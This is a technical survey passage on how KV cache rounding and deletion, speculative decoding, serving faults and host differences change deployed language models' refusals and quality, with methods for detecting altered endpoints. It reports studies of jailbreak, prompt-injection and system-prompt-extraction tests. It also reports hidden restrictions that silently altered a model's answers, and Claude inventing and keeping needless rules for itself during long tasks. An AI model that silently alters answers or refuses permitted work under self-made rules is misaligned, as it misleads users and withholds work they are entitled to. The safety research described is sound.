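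FP8 is coarser than the evenly spaced 8-bit format in the tables above. Its two common variants are E4M3, with 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, with 2. Xu and colleagues served Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with each variant and sent it 100 AdvBench requests.

| Cache format | Refused | Original refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 99 | – |
| FP8, E4M3 | 93 | 7 of 99 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 69 | 30 of 99 |

Qwen-2.5-7B was the most fragile model in the study, so these losses are probably close to the worst case. But they show that "8-bit cache" is too vague a label for a safety claim. Kübler and colleagues found that an 8-bit cache combined with 8-bit attention can also lower a model's accuracy.

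### Why some models collapse first

Each key or value is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a *channel*. A few channels have much larger numbers than the rest. Suppose a token's key contains numbers from −40 to 35, but the channels involved in refusing stay between −2 and 2. At 4 bits the levels are 5 apart, so every number between −2 and 2 rounds to 0 and the information in those channels is lost. If those channels had their own levels, the levels would be about 0.27 apart.

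Xu and colleagues propose a test for this problem. The tester rounds one layer's cache at a time and finds the layer where this costs the most refusals. At that layer, the tester compares shared levels with separate levels for each channel and computes

per-channel reduction = 1 − (share of refusals lost with separate levels) / (share lost with shared levels)

A result near 100% means that large values elsewhere were crowding out the refusal signal. The remedy is to give each group of 64 channels its own quantization levels. If the result is lower and the damage comes from a few layers, the operator can keep those layers at 16 bits.

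The remedies worked well for the worst cases. Keeping the first two of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 layers at 16 bits cut its lost refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Grouping the channels cut Gemma-2-9B's lost refusals at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. But repairing Phi-3.5-mini took 15 layers at 16 bits and 47% more memory.

The evidence for the diagnosis is weaker. Giving each channel separate levels reduced Gemma-2-9B's losses by 100%, but that figure appears to come from restoring only three lost refusals out of 56. In one 3-bit test, grouping the channels increased Llama-3.1-8B's losses by 46%. Operators who use the method should therefore rerun the refusal test after applying the remedy.

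### Dropping parts of the cache

A server can also save memory by deleting the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. When the model writes a new token, it takes a weighted average of the stored values, with weights that depend on how well each stored key matches the current token. If the tokens of one instruction have 20% of the weight and the server deletes their keys and values, the remaining weights grow by a quarter so that they still sum to 100%, and the instruction's values no longer contribute. Some of the instruction's content may remain in the stored values of later tokens, which the model computed while the instruction was still in the cache.

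Deletion rules differ in what they keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. If the system prompt has 1,000 tokens and the cache has room for 500, it might keep the first 4 and the last 496, which would delete an instruction at tokens 100 to 150. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV keeps those that receive the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt.

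In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), Chen, Geh and colleagues tested five such rules on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained a task instruction, such as a required format or language, and a "defence" that told the model not to reveal its instructions. They compressed the system prompt but not the user's message, then asked the model either to do the task or to repeat its instructions.

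With the defence placed first, the models kept following the task instruction even under heavy compression, but they soon began to reveal the system prompt. This difference arose because most compression rules kept more of the task instruction than of the defence. Leakage rose with compression, then fell at the highest levels because too little of the prompt was left to repeat. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order, the models began to disregard the task instruction much sooner.

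An operator who tested only whether the model still did its job would have missed the leak. A system prompt that tells a model not to discuss weapons could fail in the same way, but the experiment did not test refusals of harmful requests. It also covered only compression of a fixed prompt, not deletion while the model is writing a long answer.

Chen and colleagues tried two repairs. One protects chosen tokens, such as "do not disclose", from deletion. The other deletes the same share of each instruction. For example, if the cache has room for half the tokens, the server keeps 50 tokens of a 100-token defence and 150 of a 300-token task. They scored each repair by averaging the gain in task accuracy and the fall in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal deletion improved the score by 0.22 for StreamingLLM on Llama3, but by only 0.006 for H2O, which is within the uncertainty of 0.013.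 Both repairs require the operator to know where each instruction begins and ends.

Average scores can also obscure failures on harmless requests. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) found that compression methods with a small average loss of accuracy still failed badly on some prompts. Methods with better average accuracy had fewer of these failures, but still had some. Summarising and question answering suffered most.

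A better deletion rule may not solve this, because the server has to choose what to delete before the next question arrives. For example, an instruction not to reveal the system prompt seems unimportant until someone asks for the prompt. In *The risk of KV cache compression*, Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso (2026) prove that if a model can pick out single tokens sharply, no compression method can reliably beat keeping a random sample unless it uses information about future queries.

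### Reusing a prefix or a whole answer

Prefix caching reuses the keys and values of a repeated opening. In exact arithmetic this cannot change the answer, because the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. The keys and values of a system prompt are therefore the same whatever question follows.

Rounding can make cached and freshly computed results differ slightly. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token system prompt, a server with an empty cache computes the whole prompt, while a server that has already stored the opening computes only the last 8 tokens and the question. This changes how the kernels split their sums, and the stored numbers may come from a different batch or machine. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can therefore produce different results because the first one filled the cache.

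A quantised cache could make this difference larger. If an engine uses 16-bit keys when it first reads a prompt and rounds them only for storage, the first request uses the 16-bit keys for the system prompt and later requests use the rounded ones. A tester who clears the cache before every prompt would then measure a set-up that most users never get. Running the test set twice, once with the cache cleared before each prompt and once with the system prompt already cached, would reveal the difference.

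*Semantic caching* is a different technique with a similar name. The server stores whole answers, and when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one, it returns the old answer without running the model. It usually measures similarity by turning each prompt into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. "How do I open my front door without a key?" and "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" differ by one word, so the server could easily treat them as the same question. Someone trying to break into the neighbour's house would then get the advice meant for the owner, or the owner would get a refusal.

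Semantic caching can return an answer written for another prompt, and nothing about the model's weights limits this error. It can also invalidate a test that repeats prompts. A tester who needs 300 independent answers to show that a model rarely complies with a dangerous request might receive one stored answer 300 times.

### Speculative decoding: why the standard rule is exact

A large model normally runs once for every token it writes. In *speculative decoding*, a small *draft* model first proposes several tokens, for example five. The large *target* model then checks them all in a single run, which takes little longer than producing one token. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that Google has reported using the technique in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search engine, and that vLLM and other serving engines have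 it built in.

Let p be the target's probability for a proposed token and q the draft's. The server goes through the proposals from left to right and accepts each with probability

min(1, p/q)

When the server first rejects a proposed token, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement. Each token's chance of being drawn is proportional to max(0, p − q), where p is its probability under the target model and q is its probability under the draft model. The replacement is therefore always a token that the draft model proposes less often than the target model would. If the server accepts every proposal, it draws one extra token from the target model's probabilities.

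Suppose a reply can open with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "First", which leads to instructions. The target model assigns these openings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the draft model assigns them 0.5 each.

| Token | p | q | Chance of acceptance | Proposed and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| "First" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

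The server always accepts "I" and accepts "First" 60% of the time. Because the draft model proposes "First" half the time, the server rejects a proposal with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It then always substitutes "I", the only token for which p exceeds q, and the resulting output probabilities match the target model's exactly.

The same reasoning works for any number of tokens. The chance that the draft proposes a token and the server accepts it is

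q × min(1, p/q) = min(p, q)

The total chance of a rejection is the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens, which is also the number that turns those differences into probabilities for the replacement. A rejection therefore adds exactly max(0, p − q) to each token's probability, and

min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p

Since this holds at every step, whole answers also follow the target model's distribution. The draft model's quality affects only the speed. Under greedy decoding, the server accepts a proposed token only if it is the target model's most probable token.

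### Accepting more of the draft's tokens

Operators can gain speed by accepting tokens that the standard rule would reject. One relaxed rule accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q + ε). With ε = 0.2, the server in the example accepts a drafted "First" 80% of the time instead of 60%. The probability that the server outputs "First" rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and that of "I" falls from 0.7 to 0.6. This moves the answers closer to the draft model's, which is a problem if the draft model refuses less reliably than the target.

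Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed rules with greedy decoding. They paired two target models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with drafts of 0.6 billion and 1 billion weights respectively. Alone, the drafts resisted only 19.5% and 10.5% of 200 jailbreak prompts, compared with 89.5% and 91.5% for the targets. A second safety test used *prompt injection*, in which text inside a task contains new instructions for the model. The researchers tested programming with HumanEval and school maths with GSM8K.

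The paper reports the share of the gap between draft and target that each system keeps. The success rates below are converted from those shares and averaged over the six rules at various settings.

| Test | Qwen3-8B alone | Standard rule | Relaxed rules | Llama-3.1-8B alone | Standard rule | Relaxed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | 90% | 91% | 74% | 92% | 84% | 66% |
| Injections resisted | 82% | 75% | 58% | 83% | 82% | 64% |
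| HumanEval solved | 85% | 83% | 80% | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| GSM8K solved | 93% | 93% | 90% | 82% | 81% | 79% |

Compared with the standard rule, the relaxed rules lowered scores by 17 to 18 points on both safety tests and by about 3 points on the others. An operator who checked only maths and programming could therefore miss a serious loss of safety. The difference is partly due to the draft models, which could solve 40% to 50% of the maths and programming problems but almost never resisted an attack. The averages also include very permissive settings. One rule, MARS, kept almost all of Qwen3-8B's resistance to jailbreaks, though it was barely faster than ordinary decoding on those prompts.

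The opening of an answer matters most. Zhang and colleagues bound the change in any score between 0 and 1 by

change in score ≤ Σ_t TV_t × I_t

where TV_t is the distance between the relaxed and standard next-token distributions at position t, and I_t is the most that the choice of that token can change the expected score. This refines the earlier bound, which simply added up the distances, because a token that cannot affect the outcome now adds nothing. In their measurements, the relaxed rules also departed furthest from the target at the start of the answer.

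Their remedy applies the standard rule to the early tokens, then relaxes it, either gradually or all at once. They report that it reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 92.4% while keeping 99.8% of the speed-up. It would not protect against a model that begins with a refusal and then supplies the instructions anyway.

### Does the standard rule stay exact on real machines?

With greedy decoding, the standard rule should reproduce the target model's answers, but in the table Llama-3.1-8B resisted 15 fewer of the 200 jailbreaks with it than without it. Rounding differences or a software fault could be responsible.

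A more direct test found no such loss. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared three pairs of small models with and without speculation in vLLM. Of 2,859 answers, 90.7% were identical, and 10 of the 267 that differed received a different safety label. In all three pairs, the refusal rate on openly harmful requests was the same with and without speculation. For each pair, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about 7 to 8 points, so a small loss remains possible. The study also tested a 70-billion-parameter target model, but only with speculation.

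Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. Alone, it refused only 2% of harmful requests, but with it as the draft, all 4,006 final answers were identical to those produced with the normal draft. The test used greedy decoding, where theory predicts identical answers, so the result mainly shows that the software worked. The test did not cover sampling at higher temperatures, where the acceptance rule depends on probabilities rather than an exact match.

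Switching from FP16 to BF16 changed roughly half of the generated texts and moved one model's jailbreak score by 2.7 points. Kadadekar counts the scores as equivalent within a margin of 3 points, but 120 jailbreak prompts are too few to measure the shift that precisely. Kadadekar's calculation seems to treat repeated runs of the same prompts as independent evidence.

The texts can differ because the proof assumes that the target model computes the same probabilities when it checks several tokens as when it generates one. But checking three proposed tokens means processing four positions at once instead of one, which changes the rounding. The standard rule then exactly reproduces the probabilities from the checking run, which differ slightly from those that ordinary decoding would have used.

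Batch-invariant kernels should remove this difference if they cover every operation. *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, an engineer's notes, describes a vLLM test that compared answers with and without speculation, using greedy decoding and batch-invariant mode. The answers matched in all 20 runs on A100 GPUs but still diverged sometimes on the smaller L4, in one case at token 33.

The engineer found that the layer producing the logits still used an ordinary kernel, and that a compiler had generated its own code for a normalisation step, bypassing the batch-invariant version. vLLM's existing tests for batch invariance had missed the compiler problem because they ran without the compiler on that type of GPU. After changes to address both problems, the test passed consistently, but the compiler fix applied only to the test's own configuration.

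Even a perfect check of the draft model's tokens cannot protect against damage to the target model. Xu and colleagues combined speculative decoding with a quantised cache in the target, Qwen-2.5-7B, and the system refused none of the harmful requests at either 4 or 3 bits. Operators often monitor the share of draft tokens accepted, which was 38.8% with the original cache, 23.5% at 4 bits and 43.4% at 3 bits. By that measure, the 3-bit system would have looked better than the original.

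## Faults and settings that changed served models in practice

Operators change served models deliberately when they round cached values or relax the rule for accepting drafted tokens, but they also change them by accident. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic later published an explanation of each one.

### Three faults at Anthropic

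| Fault | Models | Where it occurred | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own services, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI | from 5 August, with the repair rolled out between 4 and 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Claude API on TPUs | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) | not published |
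| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Claude API on TPUs | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | not published |

The first fault sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short prompts. Some methods of extending a model to long texts make it slightly worse on short ones, so the long-context settings may have been the cause.

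On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to these servers, and the share reached 16% in one hour on 31 August. It never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock or 0.0004% on Vertex AI, so a customer's risk of being affected depended heavily on where they bought the model. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

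The share of requests affected understates the harm to some users because the routing was "sticky", meaning that the server that handled a request usually handled the follow-ups too. If the router had picked servers independently, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have reached about a third of users who sent 50 requests, but most of them only once. With sticky routing, the fault reaches fewer users but can affect a whole session.

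The second fault came from misconfigured TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a status notice and concludes from it that Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

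The third fault came from mixed numerical precision. Claude's next-token probabilities were in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32, so the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and that token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that the top token has a probability of 0.4860, which BF16 rounds to about 0.4863. If one operation sets a cut-off at 0.4863 and another compares the unrounded 0.4860 with it, the top token is excluded.

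Anthropic had noticed in December 2024 that tokens were vanishing at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second fault. The servers used *approximate top-k*, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly but may get the least likely of them wrong. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The results also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on.

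Anthropic rolled the new code back for Haiku 3.5 and then, after more user reports, for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there as well. It also switched to exact top-k, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had.

Losing the top token could turn a refusal into compliance. In the earlier example, where a reply opens with either "I" (a refusal) or "First" (instructions), losing "I" would make every reply open with "First". This would happen even to a model that normally opens with "I" 99.9% of the time, a margin wide enough to protect the refusal from rounding.

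Anthropic's account of the incident mentions safety evaluations only as part of the company's routine checks. It gives no refusal rates from before, during or after the incident, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether refusals held up or failed.

### Why the checks missed the faults

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers try the model by hand, and deploys the change to a small "canary" group. The evaluations did not show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, its final answer may be correct even if a stray Thai word appears in the middle of the solution. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

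Noise can easily hide such a fault. Suppose a misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average score would fall by 0.16 points, and if 16% were, it would fall by 3.2 points. If another 3% of answers flipped for unrelated reasons, a tester would need more than 130,000 prompts to detect the first fall reliably and about 650 to detect the second, according to the formula for paired tests. The tester would also have to run those 650 prompts during the worst hour.

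Canary groups can also miss faults. A load-balancing change made the routing fault serious more than three weeks after the fault began. The compiler fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, which a small group's traffic may never have produced.

Users had begun to complain in early August, but their reports conflicted because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) still described two faults and put the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests at "a small percentage". Customers deciding whether to repeat their own tests did not get the 16% figure until 17 September.

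Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, in addition to running quality tests continuously in production. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports while protecting privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check one small component.

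Hearn's criticism is reasonable for top-k. The most probable token must always be in the list top-k returns, and a program can check that exactly, without a benchmark or sampling error. Engineers could also compare results against CPUs, where the code that reproduced the fault ran correctly. But a test of top-k alone could have passed, because the fault appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations. The check would have to run inside the production program, at the batch sizes it serves.

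### Similar complaints, different layer

In March 2026, users of Claude Code again reported that Claude had become worse. This time, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes to Claude Code and related products, and found that its API and inference layer were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes took so long to reason that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

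On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A fault repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools until Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April. Two unrelated internal experiments had made the fault hard to reproduce.

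The third change, on 16 April, was a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

In all three cases, the serving stack correctly processed the requests it received, but the product had changed the prompt or a setting. A developer who sent fixed requests directly to the API would have seen no difference, so comparing results from the product and the API is a quick way to find which layer is at fault. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

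Users complained again in November 2026, accusing Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. According to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026), Anthropic denied training Claude to do this but acknowledged that it had earlier placed hidden restrictions on Fable 5, just after that model's release. The restrictions altered answers to some questions about language-model research without telling the user, in order to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build rival models. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June, two days after introducing them, and said its safeguards would notify users in future. A general benchmark would probably have missed the restrictions because they applied only to certain questions.

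Anthropic blames some of the November complaints on "over-caution", in which Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. The evidence on both sides is thin. Users shared logs and Claude's admissions of fault, but Drew Breunig, a company founder cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, objects that Claude almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right. A better test would be to send Claude the same research tasks repeatedly, alongside equally long tasks from other fields.

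### One set of weights, several hosts

Anyone can download and serve an open-weight model, so a dozen or more companies may offer the same model under the same name. Comparing their results can show how much the serving stack affects a model's performance. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an early comparison by Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models and their hosts. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 32 times at each host, with reasoning effort set to high.

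| Host | First median score | Median score on 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Six hosts, including Cerebras and Fireworks | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |

A Microsoft employee traced Azure's low score to an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. CompactifAI served a heavily compressed version of the model. Rounding probably doesn't explain gaps this large between medians of 32 runs. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 sampled attempts per question on a similar test, their BF16 scores varied by only about 1 point between set-ups.

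Tool calls are easier to break than maths answers, because the server has to recognise each call by its format. Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that the model performs inconsistently across hosts. Its verifier replays a fixed set of conversations and, according to EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran this test on Kimi K2 in vLLM with about 4,000 requests.

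| | Moonshot's API | vLLM at first | vLLM after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The main cause was the chat template. For security, vLLM passed on only the template options that the tokeniser declared by name, and Kimi's tokeniser did not declare the one that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. In some conversations, vLLM also turned an empty message into a list, which the template printed into the prompt as code. Finally, vLLM discarded tool calls whose identifiers did not follow the official format. Moonshot's API avoids much of this by rewriting the identifiers in earlier messages before they reach the model.

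After the repairs, the model still sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with the Enforcer, which restricts decoding to the tools offered in the request. The zero in the table's first column therefore depends on Moonshot's serving stack as well as Kimi's weights, and a host that downloads only the weights does not get the Enforcer.

The engineer notes that the missing marker would degrade any chat. It could also affect safety, because a model that has learned to refuse in the assistant's turn may not refuse if the marker that starts that turn is missing. Comparing only the weights' checksums or number formats would not reveal the fault.

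Wrong sampling settings are another common cause. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the odd scores reported for a later Kimi model to them. The company's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a `top_p` of 0.95 in thinking mode. Differences between hosts remained widespread, so Moonshot built six tests that cover settings, images, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers. It uses the long answers to find cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

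OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* gives hosts similar advice. They must convert requests into the format used in training, return the model's reasoning so that developers can send it back between tool calls, and adapt their code to MXFP4 weights. In OpenAI's quick test of tool calling, an implementation should produce no invalid requests and score above 90% on two measures. One counts a task as passed if any of several attempts succeeds, and the other requires all of them to succeed. OpenAI presents this as a check for major problems and also recommends benchmarks in mathematics, science and health.

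A year after the first comparison, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a broader one, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. Its three tests cover tool calling, difficult academic questions and recall from long documents. Artificial Analysis runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference, and reports each host's score as a percentage of the reference's. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists the software, hardware and number formats of each reference, including the KV cache's format, which is BF16 for gpt-oss-120b and FP8 for the other two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

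Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. Some hosts also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same effort setting. The main problem with GLM-5.2 was a low limit on answer length, which cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Hosts with the tightest limits scored no more than half as high as the reference on the academic questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

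The index averages the three tests, so a serious fault on one test can look mild. A host that scores 22% on tool calling instead of the reference's 37%, and matches the reference on the other two tests, gets an index of about 86%.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts. Ten scored at least 97% of the reference, while Together AI scored 81% and Google Vertex 78%. Amazon, which was near the bottom of the 2025 comparison, scored 104%. The two comparisons used different tests, but an old score is still a poor guide to how a host performs now.

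Providers can serve the same model in the same nominal number format and get very different results. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* labels both Nebius and DeepInfra as FP4, a 4-bit format, but Nebius matched the reference while DeepInfra reached only 73% of it. Something other than the nominal number of bits must account for much of that gap, such as the quantisation method, the output limit or the handling of tool calls.

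None of these checks measures refusals, so a host could pass all of Moonshot's tests, OpenAI's tests and the index with a fault that made the model comply with harmful requests. The closest evidence comes from a personal blog, where Durner reports that security evaluation results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between an RTX 5090 GPU with the Transformers library and an H100 with vLLM. Both the hardware and the software differed, so either could be responsible.

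### Random rounding and systematic faults

Answer flips caused by rounding differences between batches or chips mostly cancel out over many prompts, but a systematic fault shifts answers in the same direction each time it occurs. If Azure's servers run every request at medium effort, a larger test will measure the resulting loss more precisely but won't average it out. Quantisation can have either effect, as the tests of 4-bit builds showed.

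Systematic faults have done far more documented harm than changes in rounding between batches or chips. At their worst, they sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, stopped more than four-fifths of Kimi K2's tool calls and halved scores on hard questions. By comparison, batching changed about 0.16% of safety labels in small models, according to Kadadekar's corrected estimate. The record is somewhat one-sided, because users notice obvious errors such as Thai characters in their answers but don't report refusals that flipped when the model's top choices were nearly tied. It also describes almost entirely losses of quality, because neither the companies nor the outside testers published refusal rates for these faults.

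The compiler fault belongs partly to both groups. Two roundings of the same probability differed by a fraction of a percentage point, which would normally have had almost no effect on sampled answers. The difference became serious because the sampling code relied on the two values matching, and the workaround then hid a worse problem for eight months. An operator who tests only whether numerical differences are small could miss this kind of fault, so the test also has to check which tokens remain available for sampling.

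## Detecting a changed model from outside

Artificial Analysis scores hosts on tool calls, difficult questions and recall, so it can miss a change that doesn't affect those scores. A more general check is to collect enough answers from an API to test whether they follow the same distribution as answers from a trusted copy of the model. The tester doesn't need access to the provider's machines or a way to judge which answers are good.

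### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a changed model as a *two-sample test*. The tester picks a set of prompts and samples answers from the API and from a reference, using the same temperature and length limit. For an open model, the tester can run the published weights on their own GPUs as the reference. The *null hypothesis* is that both sources give every answer the same probability. The test rejects it if the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

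Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It relies on a *kernel*, k, a function that scores how similar two texts are (unrelated to GPU kernels).

MMD = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z)

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, and z and z′ are two API answers to it. If both sources have the same distribution, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the MMD is close to zero.

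Their preferred kernel is based on the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two texts differ. It counts the positions that match:

k(y, z) = Σ_i 1[y_i = z_i]

where the bracket is 1 if the two texts have the same token at position i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tester collects four answers from each source to the question about the neighbour's door, and treats each word as a token.

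| Source | Answers |
|---|---|
| Reference | "I can't help" three times, "I can't assist" once |
| API | "I cannot help" three times, "I cannot assist" once |

The four reference answers form six pairs. Three pairs match in all three words and three match in two, so the average is 2.5. The API's answers also average 2.5. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each source, ten match in two words and six in one, which gives an average of 1.625. So

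MMD = 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1.625 = 1.75

A *permutation test* shows whether 1.75 is unusually large. The tester pools the eight answers, splits them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recalculates the MMD each time. Of the 70 splits, only the original and the same split with the groups swapped reach 1.75. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, so the test rejects the null hypothesis at the usual 5% threshold.

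However, all eight answers are refusals, and the two sources differ only in whether they contract "cannot". A rejection shows that the texts differ, but the tester has to read or label them to find out whether the model has become less safe.

A kernel that counts only exact matches can detect any difference given enough answers, but a small sample of long answers may contain no two identical texts. The Hamming kernel needs fewer answers but compares each position separately. If the reference answered "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, and the API answered "yes no" or "no yes" equally often, its MMD would be zero even though the two never gave the same answer.

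### Which changes the test detects

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text as prompts and sampled an average of ten 50-token continuations per prompt from each source. The test's *power* (the probability that it detects a real difference) had a median of 77.4% across the alterations and five models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The altered versions were 4-bit, 8-bit and FP16 copies, and models with watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text.

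The test was much worse at detecting FP16 copies, which differ from the full-precision reference only by slight rounding. This suits a tester who wants to catch substitutions but ignore harmless format changes.

After Llama-3 8B was fine-tuned (trained further) on programming examples for only 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts had nothing to do with programming. The test always detected a switch to a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected the switch about 75% of the time for some pairs.

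### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models at nine hosts, for a total of 31 *endpoints* (each one model at one host). The most expensive test cost less than a dollar.

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed from Meta's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
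| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 12 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The eleven failures are unlikely to be due to chance, because the significance level was 1% and an endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected it. Since honest hosts may use different number formats, Gao and colleagues compared each endpoint with Meta's weights in both FP32 and FP16, and counted it as different only if it differed from both. This reduces false alarms caused by number format but makes the test less likely to detect real changes. Other legitimate differences, such as a different chat template, could still cause false alarms.

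The audit could not identify the causes. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference's. When asked to continue a text about a book of film interviews, the reference named various publishers and years, while all three Perplexity answers shown in the paper gave "New York: St. Martin's Press, 1988". A lower temperature could reduce variety without any change to the weights. Fireworks had disclosed semantic caching, which could also make answers less varied.

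The size of the MMD is also a poor measure of harm. Across pairs of endpoints and reference models, it explained only 39% of the variation in how much their programming scores differed. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but that distance doesn't reliably show how much its performance differed.

Several endpoints passed the test on some kinds of prompt and failed on others. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming and general instructions. Amazon's Llama-3 8B passed on Wikipedia text and programming but failed on general instructions. Passing on one kind of prompt therefore doesn't show that an endpoint would pass on another, and none of these three prompt sets was designed to test refusals.

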